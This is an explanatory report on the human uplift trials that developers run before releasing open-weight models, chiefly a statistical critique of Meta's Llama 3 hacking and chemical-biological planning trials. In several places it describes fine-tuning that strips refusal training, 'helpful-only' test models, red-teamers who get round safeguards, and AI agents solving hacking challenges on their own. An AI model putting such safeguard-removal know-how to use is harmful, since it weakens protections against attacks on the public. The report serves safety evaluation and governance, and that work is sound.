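# Developer-run misuse uplift studies published with open-weight model releases

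## What an uplift study measures, and the first trials before Llama 3

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Before publishing the weights, a few developers test whether the model would help people carry out cyberattacks or plan chemical and biological attacks, and they release the results with the model. Meta did this for Llama 3 in July 2024, using human volunteers. OpenAI did it for gpt-oss in August 2025, after training the model to comply with harmful requests. Reflection did it in November 2026, comparing its model Beam with a rival open model.

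Uplift is how much a model improves a person's performance on a harmful task. The developer running an uplift study usually wants to release the model, and a finding of no significant uplift gives it an argument for doing so. The strength of that argument depends on what the study compared and how many people took part.

### Why open weights raise a separate question

After launch, a company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for abuse, block a customer, repair a safeguard or switch the model off. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that a company loses all of these options when it publishes the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call such releases "one-directional"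 because a company can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back.

The safeguards are also weaker, because fine-tuning (further training on a comparatively small set of examples) can undo the training that makes a model decline dangerous requests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers have tried to build models that resist such tampering, but the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes work that reversed these protections with fewer than 100 training examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to resist tampering better.

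Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. But one capable person can make an altered copy and share it with everyone else.

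Testing an open-weight model with its refusals left on measures a safeguard that a determined attacker can remove. The result also has to hold for years, since outsiders will keep improving the model after release. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to predict a model's performance three to six months ahead, and 12 to 24 months ahead if they intend to publish the weights.

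### Uplift, baseline and two kinds of risk

Suppose that researchers devise an exercise that stands in for one step of an attack. Of every hundred people who try it with an internet search engine, ten succeed. With the search engine and an open model that is already available, eighteen succeed. With the search engine and a new model, twenty do. (The figures are invented.)

A study's baseline is what it compares the model with. The same model might give an uplift of ten percentage points over the internet and two over an existing open model, and a developer could report either number.

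Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing tools already make possible. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, whatever else is available. In the example, the two extra successes are relevant to marginal risk if the existing model is the baseline. Absolute risk depends on all twenty successes, and also on how many people would ever attempt the attack and how much damage they would do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers prefer to work with marginal risk partly because the number of attempts and the damage are very hard to estimate for rare catastrophes. Judging a marginal increase still requires some idea of how large the existing risk is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, which is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark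 attacks.

There is a sensible case for using the best existing model as the baseline. If an equally capable model with weaker protections is already available, withholding a second one makes the world little safer and deprives researchers and small firms of a useful model. The case is strongest when the existing model is open-weight, because nobody can withdraw it.

Small increases can add up across releases. If five developers in turn each release a model that adds two points to the last one, successes in the example rise from ten to twenty, though every developer can truthfully report a small increase. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already released, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which one they mean.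 Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, at least six of which, including Meta and OpenAI, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. The brief also disputes the assumption that a second, similar model adds no risk, because an attacker might combine two models with slightly different strengths and a company can easily misjudge what a rival's model can do.

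### Testing people and testing models

A human uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who lack it, or compares the same people with and without it. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) places most such studies in the tradition of the randomised controlled trial, which assigns the treatment by chance. If volunteers chose for themselves whether to use the model, those who chose it might differ from the others in skill or motivation, and the comparison could not separate the effect of those differences from the effect of the model.

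Most safety testing makes no such comparison. Developers more often run proxy evaluations, which test the model on a skill thought necessary for harm, such as answering questions about failed laboratory procedures or solving practice hacking exercises. These tests are cheap, and a developer can repeat them on every new model. But a high score doesn't show whether a person could use the model's answers, and a low score may only mean that the testers worded the questions badly. A person using the model can rephrase a question, notice a mistake and look elsewhere for missing information.

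Human trials also have weaknesses, most obviously their cost. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies, whose samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Researchers have to recruit again when a new model comes out. They also cannot recruit terrorists, so they use students, scientists or company employees instead, some of whom get little help from the model because they have hardly used one before.

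Human trials also need a stand-in task, because no ethical study lets its volunteers build a weapon. Volunteers instead handle a harmless substitute in a laboratory or write a plan on paper. Many of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues consulted found paper tasks a highly dubious guide to real attacks. A study must also choose one or a few of the many routes to harm. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that failing to find uplift on the route studied does not rule it out on the others.

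### Significance and power

Two groups given the same task will have somewhat different average scores even if neither has an advantage, because people differ. A significance test calculates the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, or 5%.

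The convention limits false alarms but not how often studies miss real effects, which small studies often do. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%.

From these two numbers one can work out roughly what a study is able to see. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores scatter around their average. Averages of n people scatter less, and the gap between two such averages has a typical error of √(2/n) standard deviations. To count as significant at the 5% level, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 of these errors. For that to happen in 80% of studies, the true gap has to be larger by another 0.84, which makes 2.8 in all. So for two groups of n people each:

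smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

If the same n people do the task twice, once with the model and once without, each person serves as his or her own comparison, and the formula becomes:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 / √n standard deviations

The second formula uses the standard deviation of the change in each person's score. This equals the ordinary standard deviation when the correlation between people's two scores is 0.5, and it is smaller when the correlation is higher.

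| n | Two groups of n | n people measured twice |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

An effect of 0.79 standard deviations is big and would put the average person with the model ahead of almost four-fifths of the people without it. A study with 25 people in each group will usually detect an effect of that size but will often miss anything much smaller. Its null result, meaning no statistically significant difference, is therefore compatible with either a useless model or a fairly helpful one. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

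### Two trials from January 2024

Meta's biological study most resembles two trials published in January 2024. RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran one, and OpenAI ran the other on its closed model GPT-4.

In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of researchers to play attackers and write a plan for a biological attack. There were twelve main teams of three across four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two had the internet plus one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale, discussed their scores at a two-day meeting and scored again. The study combined the biological and operational scores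 into one "viability" score using a geometric mean, so that strength in one could not fully make up for weakness in the other.

Plans from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and those from the teams with a model averaged 3.30. The 0.22-point difference had a p-value of 0.64. No plan came near the "satisfactory" range, which begins at 7.

This is weak evidence of no effect, because the study compared only four teams against eight. Mouton and colleagues' published statistics imply a typical error of about 0.45 points in the difference, and an effect would have to be about 2.8 times that, or roughly 1.3 points, to be detected reliably. The study could easily have missed a model that raised every plan by a whole point, from 3.5 to 4.5. Differences between the teams also seem to have mattered more than the models did. Three extra teams took part in one scenario, all with access to a model.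 Two of them knew little about biology or language models, and they produced the worst and third-worst plans of the fifteen. The other extra team, whose members were skilled at getting round a model's safeguards, produced the best plan, though only four experts scored it and it did not go through the meeting that had lowered the other teams' marks. Judging by the chat logs, this team did well because it read the scientific literature carefully.

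Both models had their safeguards on, which makes the results harder to apply to open-weight models. One of them refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. Someone who had downloaded an open model could have trained it to stop refusing.

OpenAI dealt with that problem for half of its participants. Its *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which 100 people worked alone: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of the biologists and half of the students to use only the internet, and the rest to use the internet plus GPT-4, making four groups of 25. The biologists with GPT-4 had a research version that did not refuse, while the students had the ordinary one. Everyone had up to five hours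 to complete five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant. The biologists' larger gain could be due to the missing refusals or to the difference in expertise between the groups, and the trial cannot separate the two.

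With 25 people per condition, the formula gives a smallest detectable effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, but OpenAI used a stricter test than the formula assumes. Because a study that makes many comparisons will find some significant by chance, OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make fifty comparisons. If OpenAI counted them all, the threshold fell to 0.1% and the smallest detectable effect rose to about 1.1 standard deviations. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that a test of total accuracy alone, with no correction, would have been significant, so the null result depended partly on how many comparisons OpenAI chose to make.

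OpenAI concluded that the research version of GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats, and said that its sample could reveal only very large effects. Mouton and colleagues had judged attack planning to be beyond the models of the time, although they allowed that unsuitable participants or a flawed design could have produced the same null result even if the models were dangerous. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, Walsh (2024) warned against taking either study as conclusive. RAND itself later published a very different judgement on newer systems. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that flawed safety assessments may be creating a false sense of security.

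OpenAI also questioned its use of standard statistical methods, which keep false positives rare. It wrote that in a test meant to warn of a dangerous model, a false negative could be far more harmful than a false positive.

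## Meta's trial of Llama 3 as a hacking assistant

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on 23 July 2024, six months after the RAND and OpenAI trials. (Meta calls the whole Llama 3.1 family "Llama 3" in its papers.) The same day, it reported a hacking trial in which 62 of its own employees attacked one practice computer without the model and another with it.

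*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama team, 2024), the technical paper for the release, covers the trial in a single paragraph. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), which presents a set of Meta tests covering eight security risks, describes it at more length. Meta released the automated tests for anyone to run, but these do not include the human trial. In September 2024, Meta added an appendix to the *CYBERSECEVAL 3* paper with the trial's full procedure, p-values and limitations. Many developers disclose less. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that model cards, the documents developers publish alongside their models, often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week.

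### One hour without the model, one hour with it

Half of the 62 volunteers were experts in offensive security, the practice of attacking systems to find their weaknesses. The other 31, called "novices", had technical backgrounds but no security expertise, so they knew much more about computers than most people.

Each participant first spent an hour attacking a machine on Hack The Box, an online service for practising hacking, with the open internet but no language model. Five to ten minutes later, most of them began an hour on a different machine with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Wan and colleagues call the exercises capture-the-flag challenges, which usually means puzzles in which players recover a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system, but the goal here was full control of the machine. Participants received the machine's network address but not its name, which presumably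 kept them from looking up a published solution.

Both machines came from the service's easy category. Meta randomised which machine each person attacked first, so that a difference in difficulty between them could not be mistaken for an effect of the model.

The model ran in a chat window and had no connection to the target. Participants copied text between the chat and their own terminal, and could choose how much to use the model. Meta did not tell them which model it was. Wan and colleagues describe the model as "unmoderated", but call the version in their phishing test "helpful-only". Outsiders later complained that Meta had tested safety-tuned models.

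In the baseline condition, participants could use the internet but no language model. By July 2024 a would-be hacker could use GPT-4 and several open models, so the comparison cannot show what the release of Llama 3 added to the tools already available. Wan and colleagues conclude that Llama 3's cyber risks are comparable to those of other leading models. That conclusion must rest on their automated tests, since nobody in the human trial used a rival model.

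Meta divided each attack into four phases for scoring: finding out which services the target runs, finding a weakness, getting in as an ordinary user, and gaining full control. Participants noted when they thought they had completed each phase. The study lead then checked these notes against a record of the commands participants had typed, corrected the times, and removed any phase that did not meet the written criteria.

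### Results

| | Novices (31) | Experts (31) |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed without the model | 32 | no count given |
| Phases completed with the model | 39 | no count given |
| Change | 22% more | 6% fewer |
| Average time saved per phase | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| p-value | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The 31 novices completed an average of about one of the four phases in the first hour and about one and a quarter in the second. None gained full control of a machine in either hour. The difference between the two hours looked largest in the second phase, finding a weakness, but it was not statistically significant either.

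The time savings cover only people who reached the same point in both hours. A novice who found a weakness with the model but not without it was not counted in the nine-minute figure for that phase. This explains how the experts could be slightly faster with the model and still complete fewer phases. Wan and colleagues do not report how many people the averages cover. They add that the phases on which novices saved time would not have taken them much longer without the model.

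In a survey after the second hour, 22 of the 31 novices and 17 of the 31 experts said they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model. Sixteen novices and twelve experts thought it had helped them reach their goals "quite a bit" or "a lot". Only one result in favour of the model was statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Novices found that the work took less mental effort with the model, with 22 reporting a reduction and two an increase.

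The experts' comments were more critical. One thought the model was good at weighing possible next steps but poor at picking specific exploits. Another complained that it wasted time by being more helpful than necessary, and a third was glad to find it "as bad as I am" at the exercises. It is unclear how many experts found its suggestions useful because the paper's figures conflict. The share who found them relevant and useful about half the time or more is 42% in the text but 61% (19 of 31) in the table of answers.

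People's survey answers about how much the model helped them were also only weakly correlated with the time they saved. The correlations were all below 0.2, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match.

### The model always came second

Everyone attacked the first machine without the model and the second with it. Any difference between the two hours therefore has two parts:

observed change = effect of the model + effect of going second

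The trial measured only the combined effect of practice and the model. Participants used the model in their second session, after an hour on the same kind of problem, and that practice could have helped them. Meta picked machines that called for different attacks, but the opening phase is much the same on any machine. If practice alone accounted for the novices' gain of seven phases, the model did nothing for them.

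Going second could also have hurt the results with the model. Meta scheduled two and a half hours for each session, and some of the early sessions overran. Everybody still got the full hour with the model, but participants with meetings afterwards may have felt rushed. One participant was reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because the observers might want the complete output, and said that waiting slowed the work down. Wan and colleagues reproduce one exchange in which the answer took 37 seconds to generate, and ten such answers would take up about a tenth of the hour. If these pressures kept the novices from completing seven more phases, the model's real contribution was fourteen phases, twice what the trial recorded.

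Recruiting more people would not have solved this, because with the same order it would only have given a more precise estimate of the same sum.

The usual remedy is to reverse the order for half the participants. A capture-the-flag experiment described in a document from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, did this by counterbalancing the control and treatment versions of each challenge between two groups. The effect of going second then falls equally on both conditions and cancels out. It does not cancel out completely if people who start with the model learn something from it that they use in the hour without it. Even so, reversing the order for half the employees would have made Meta's result much easier to interpret, without requiring more volunteers.

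Separate groups avoid the problem altogether, and 15 of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners used them, but they need more people. If Meta had split its 31 novices into one group with the model and one without, the smallest effect it could reliably detect would have been about one standard deviation, twice as large as when each novice worked both with and without the model. With so few volunteers, it made sense to test each person twice.

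RAND had enough participants for separate groups when it ran a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the 157 participants had access to AI tools and half did not. Most differences were again not significant. On the easiest of three attacks, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. No participant had a practice round before receiving the AI, so novices can gain more even without one. This makes it a little more plausible that the model caused some of the gain among Meta's novices, although RAND used newer and stronger models.

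### What 31 people could reveal

With 31 people each measured twice, the smallest detectable effect is 0.50 standard deviations (2.8/√31). An effect of that size means that roughly seven in ten people do better with the model than without it, compared with five in ten by chance. A trial of this size would miss a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations about six times in ten.

In a summary of Meta's tests, Wan and colleagues list high variance and possible confounding as limitations, "meaning only large effect sizes can be detected". They had expected high variance and wanted a bigger sample, but ran short of volunteers, Hack The Box accounts and staff to supervise the sessions.

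Meta did not publish the variances, so it is hard to tell how large an effect half a standard deviation represents. If the change in the number of phases a novice completed had a standard deviation of one phase, the trial could reliably have detected a gain of half a phase per person, or about 16 phases on top of the original 32. The novices gained seven. If the standard deviation was half a phase, a total gain of eight would have been enough, and the null result would be considerably more informative. Without the variances, readers also cannot put a margin of error around the 22% or the nine minutes, or check whether a test that compared each person with themselves would have reached a different answer.

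The test that Meta did run offers another way in. A log-rank test compares how quickly two groups complete something, while allowing for people who run out of time. Each time somebody completes a phase, it compares that event with what one would expect if people in both groups were equally likely to be next. What matters for its sensitivity is the number of completions, which Meta did publish for the novices. For two groups of similar size, a standard approximation is:

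smallest detectable ratio of completion rates ≈ e^(5.6/√d)

Here d is the total number of completions in both groups, and 5.6 is twice the usual 2.8. The novices completed 32 + 39 = 71 phases, which gives a ratio of 1.94. The trial could therefore reliably detect an improvement only if the model made novices complete phases at almost twice the normal rate.

Applied backwards from the p-value of 0.34, the same approximation suggests that novices completed phases at a rate about 25% higher with the model. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 20% lower to twice as high. These figures are rough because the approximation treats every phase as the work of a different person, although each novice took part in both hours and could complete several phases. The experts' phase counts are missing, so the same calculation is not possible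 for them. Even if they had completed nearly every phase available to them, the trial could reliably have detected only a change of more than 40% in their completion rate.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a trial run of a laboratory exercise with volunteers, argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. It recommends a rich description of how AI changes the way people work, partly on the grounds that nobody currently uses these studies for a simple go or no-go decision. Meta could have written such a description because it had a record of the commands that every participant typed, but it published mostly totals, survey answers and a few remarks. However, a company about to publish a model's weights does face a go or no-go decision, and it cannot reverse the release.

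### Easy machines and a chat window

Hack The Box users had mostly rated the two machines in the lowest three of the service's ten difficulty categories. Meta warned that the model might help more or less on harder targets and on ones that require rarer kinds of attack. The easy machines may have left the experts little room to improve. The novices could not complete the last phase with or without the model, so results from that phase could not show whether it helped them.

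An hour with an unfamiliar chatbot is also a narrow test of a model that people will use for years. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies often confuse how well people can use AI for a task today with how well they would use it a few years after a model's release, when they have had time to learn. Meta's trial addressed present use, but later use matters at least as much for an open-weight model.

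Meta also tested Llama 3 without a human operator, in 43 automated runs where two of the models issued commands to try to break into a Windows machine. They were good at finding the services it ran, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. Wan and colleagues used only simple prompting, and acknowledged that attackers who fine-tuned the model or built better software around it might do better.

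Such software and the models have both improved a great deal since then. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the challenges from RAND's human trial to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands itself. People using chatbots had almost never completed the harder ones, even with eight hours. Claude Code, running models available in April 2026, solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, and the whole set cost less than 20 dollars. The result shows that a trial of people using chatbots can reveal little about what a later system will do by itself. It is not evidence that Meta misjudged Llama 3, which was far weaker than these models.

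### How Meta worded the result

Wan and colleagues are most cautious in the appendix, where they write that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the model, chance or some unmeasured bias produced the differences they saw. In the main text, they more confidently call the uplift "negligible" for novices and experts alike, and describe any benefit to novices as marginal and inconsistent. The result is uncertain, however. The 22% increase could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with an effect too large to call negligible.

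*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reported "insignificant uplift", which a statistician would take to mean "not statistically significant" and an ordinary reader would take to mean "too small to matter". Beyond that conclusion, the paper gave the number of participants but no results or limitations.

Meta made its strongest claim in the public announcement, *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024). It lists the scaling of manual hacking, which the human trial tested, together with phishing and the automated attacks, and states that across all these evaluations "we have not detected a meaningful uplift in actor abilities". This is literally true, but the announcement leaves out the size of the trial, so readers had no way to know that the trial could detect only a very large uplift.

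## Meta's trial of Llama 3 in planning chemical and biological attacks

Before releasing Llama 3, Meta ran another trial in which pairs of people wrote plans for a chemical or biological attack, some with the model and some without. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the model made no significant difference to the quality of the plans, and Meta concluded that releasing it carried a low risk. The design avoided some of the hacking trial's problems, but Meta published much less about this trial. The paper covers it in five paragraphs and doesn't give any scores or the number of participants.

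### Two people, six hours and a written plan

Each team of two had six hours to write a fictitious operational plan for a biological or chemical attack. The plan had to cover acquiring the agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. The scenarios required teams to deal with practical obstacles such as restricted materials, laboratory procedures and the need for secrecy. Meta developed the study with specialists in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons.

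Meta recruited people for their scientific or operational experience and sorted them into two-person teams by skill. Members of low-skill teams had no formal training, while members of moderate-skill teams had some formal training and practical experience in science or operations.

The control teams had only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model with either 405 billion or 70 billion parameters. The model could search the web, read PDF files, run Python code and use the calculation service Wolfram Alpha. It could also retrieve passages from hundreds of scientific papers, which Meta had found with a keyword search and loaded in advance.

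These tools made the trial a tougher test of the model than the hacking trial, which used a plain chat window. They also meant that Meta was comparing the internet with the model and its tools combined. The control teams do not seem to have had the collection of papers, so the papers might have explained any better performance by the other teams. This makes the null result more reassuring, because the teams with the model had an extra advantage and Meta still found no significant difference.

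Meta compared separate teams, so practice could not distort the result as it could in the hacking trial. However, the paper says that Meta "assigned" teams to the two conditions but not whether it did so at random, so a more skilled control group could have masked a benefit from the model.

Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored the plans at each of the four stages, on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and probability of success. They then compared and revised their scores over structured rounds, a method called the Delphi process. RAND's trial had used a similar procedure. This reduces random disagreement between markers, which makes real differences between teams easier to detect, although experts can also converge on the same mistake. Meta's paper does not report whether the markers knew which teams had used the model, which could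 have affected their scores. OpenAI's markers did not know.

Finally, Meta combined the stage scores into one comprehensive score but did not explain how. Combining scores can hide a benefit confined to one stage. Suppose the combined score was a simple average and the correlation between any two stage scores was 0.5. If the model improved one stage by a full standard deviation and did nothing for the other three, the combined score would rise by only about 0.32 of its own standard deviation. Detecting that reliably would take more than 150 teams in each group. A gain at one stage could be decisive if that stage was the attackers' only obstacle, though it may be harmless if the attack would still fail at another.

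### A null result without a sample size

Meta found no significant uplift when it compared all the teams that had a model with the control teams. The paper does not give the number of teams, their average scores, the size of the difference between them, a p-value or a confidence interval. It does give the number of participants in the hacking trial.

A developer has good reason to keep some details of such a trial secret, including the scenarios and the plans. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. The number of teams and their average score don't need this protection, because nobody could use them to build a weapon.

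Their reporting standard appeared a year after the trial and mainly covers automated tests, so Meta could not have followed it, but it is still a useful list of what an outside reader needs. They ask developers to report how uncertain the results are, how closely the markers agreed, which safeguards were active during testing, and what result would have indicated a dangerous model. Meta reported none of these, which was not unusual. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) lists the sample size of a similar exercise for Anthropic's Claude 3 as "not specified". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows that fuller disclosure is possible, giving the numbers of teams (527) and expert markers (67) and the statistical tests used.

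Meta says it ran a preliminary study that included "a robust power analysis ensuring that our sample size was sufficient for statistical analysis". This was good practice, and it suggests that Meta planned this trial's size more carefully than that of the hacking trial, for which it had run short of volunteers. But whether a sample is large enough depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect, and Meta published neither the effect size it chose nor the resulting number of teams.

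The table shows how much depends on that number. All the counts are hypothetical, and they are of teams rather than people because each pair produces one plan.

| Teams per arm | People in total | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) | Chance of missing a true effect of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 1.25 | 80% |
| 20 | 80 | 0.89 | 65% |
| 50 | 200 | 0.56 | 30% |

With 10 teams in each group, the trial could reliably detect an effect only if the average team with the model would beat at least about 89% of the control teams. With 50 teams in each group, that threshold would be about 71%.

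The low end of the table is realistic. RAND's main comparison had twelve teams in total, and the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a bioweapons planning trial in which Anthropic used groups of 8 to 10 people. To detect an effect of half a standard deviation with 80% power, Meta would have needed about 63 teams per arm, or 252 people in total. That is more than twice the median sample in the studies that Paskov and colleagues examined. If Meta did recruit that many people, it did not report the sample size, even though that would have been the strongest support for its conclusion.

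### Why the subgroup results add little

Meta says the result also held within subgroups, for example when it analyzed the two models or the two types of weapon separately. It does not mention a separate analysis of low-skill and moderate-skill teams, though the trial recruited both.

These extra null results may look like further confirmation, but they come from the same teams divided into smaller groups. For groups of unequal size, a and b, the smallest detectable effect is about 2.8 × √(1/a + 1/b) standard deviations. Suppose that Meta had 60 teams, with 20 in the control group and 20 using each model, and that half of each group planned a biological attack:

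| Comparison | Teams with a model | Control teams | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, both weapon types | 40 | 20 | 0.77 |
| 405B only, both weapon types | 20 | 20 | 0.89 |
| Both models, biological only | 20 | 10 | 1.08 |
| 405B only, biological only | 10 | 10 | 1.25 |

If the model helped all teams equally and the full comparison didn't detect the effect, the smaller comparisons probably wouldn't either. Correcting for the number of comparisons, as OpenAI did in its GPT-4 trial, would make them even less likely to detect it.

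Subgroups are still worth examining because an average can hide an effect confined to one of them. In the same hypothetical trial, suppose that the 405B model raised scores by 0.8 standard deviations and the 70B model did nothing. The average gain across both models would be 0.4, and the full comparison would detect it only about three times in ten. A comparison using the 405B teams alone would detect the effect about seven times in ten. The separate result for the 405B model is therefore useful, particularly because it was the most capable model in the release, but nobody outside Meta can judge how informative that result is without knowing the number of teams.

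### From similar scores to low risk

After "validating" the results with CBRNE specialists, Meta assessed that there was "a low risk that release of Llama 3 models will increase ecosystem risk" from chemical or biological attacks. Taken literally, this means the release probably would not increase the risk at all, which is a stronger claim than saying any increase would be small. Inferring this from the plans' scores requires several assumptions.

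Meta had to assume the trial was large enough to detect any difference that mattered. Even a modest difference in the average could matter, because the danger comes from the few best plans. Suppose only plans at least two standard deviations above the control average would have a realistic chance of working. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of control plans would be that good. Raising every score by half a standard deviation would increase the share to about 6.7%, nearly tripling it. A trial with 20 teams per arm would miss that improvement about two times in three.

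The conclusion also depends on written plans being a good guide to what people could actually do. Plans could overstate the model's effect if it makes them more detailed and better written without making the attack more likely to succeed, or understate it if the model is most useful for solving problems that come up during laboratory work, which nobody in this trial attempted. The paper describes the trial as a test of whether Llama 3 could help people plan attacks, but Meta widened this in its public announcement to whether it could help them "plan or carry out" attacks. Only laboratory trials can directly test whether the model helps with the practical work.

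Volunteers working in pairs for six hours may not resemble real attackers, who could take months and recruit people with the skills they lack. Meta said in the announcement that it tested threats from low- and moderate-skilled actors because it believed these would meaningfully increase the risk, in line with research on other models. That choice is sensible if experts have little to learn from a chatbot, but the biologists' larger gain in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial is weak evidence against that assumption.

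The hardest assumption to defend for an open-weight release is that the model in the trial was as helpful as the one attackers would use. In *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024), the Center for AI Policy inferred from Meta's paper that the company had tested only the safety-tuned version. Meta's paper does not make clear whether this was true of this trial, or report how often the model refused to help. If it refused often, the similar scores might reflect only safeguards that attackers could remove.

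Meta's choice of the internet as the baseline supports its conclusion, because the internet is a more demanding comparison than a rival model would have been. A model that gives no help beyond the internet is unlikely to add much for someone who already has the internet and another chatbot. But if the trial missed a small uplift, the added harm could still be large, depending on the number of attempts and the damage from each success. Meta would need to argue that attempts are rare, or that something other than planning prevents most of them from succeeding.

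Meta's specialists may have made such an argument. Someone who knows how hard it is to produce and spread a biological agent could have good reasons to think a better written plan would change little, and those reasons would support the low-risk judgement independently of the trial. But Meta gives none of them, and it does not say who the specialists were, whether they had also marked the plans, or whether any of them disagreed. In the announcement, Meta adds only that external experts assisted with the testing.

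Meta's judgement fit the other evidence available at the time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found that none of the studies it reviewed that compared models with the internet had reported a statistically significant increase in risk, but it noted that their samples were limited. Several small trials would often all find no significant effect even if the models were moderately helpful, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

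### Reusing the result for later models

Meta later cited the trial in the cards for several other models. The card for the Llama 3.1 family, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024), mentions the uplift testing under a heading that covers all five CBRNE categories, although the trial dealt only with chemical and biological weapons. The card gives no method, sample size or result. It also covers a model with 8 billion parameters, for which the paper reports no separate result.

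In September 2024, Meta released Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.2 1b*, calls them "smaller and less capable derivatives" and states that the testing of the 70B and 405B models also applies to them. This inference is reasonable because the small models scored 49% and 63% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 87% for the 405B model. If the strongest model gave people little help, the weaker ones probably give less. But the inference cannot be more certain than the original result, and small models are cheaper to run and retrain.

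The 11- and 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models that Meta released the same day could also interpret images, which the teams' Llama 3 models could not. Meta supplemented the old trial with "additional targeted evaluations" and concluded that image understanding was unlikely to have increased the models' scientific capabilities, according to its model card, *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* (2024). The card does not describe these evaluations or give their results.

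The argument from weaker models does not work for Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, again cites uplift testing of the "Llama 3 family" and reports no new trial. Its benchmark table shows the new model ahead of the earlier 70B model on most tests, and ahead of the 405B model on some. On competition mathematics it scored 77%, against 68% for the earlier 70B model and 74% for the 405B. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the scores were 50.5%, 48% and 49%, which are too close to show a real difference. These results do not show that Llama 3.3 was more useful for planning an attack, but they do show that Meta was applying the null result to a model that was better in some respects than those it had tested.

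Meta's later reporting was no more informative. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) found that the company reported CBRNE testing with minimal detail and no quantitative results. The institute's companion list of human uplift trials included one by Anthropic and none by Meta.

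## How outsiders read Meta's null results

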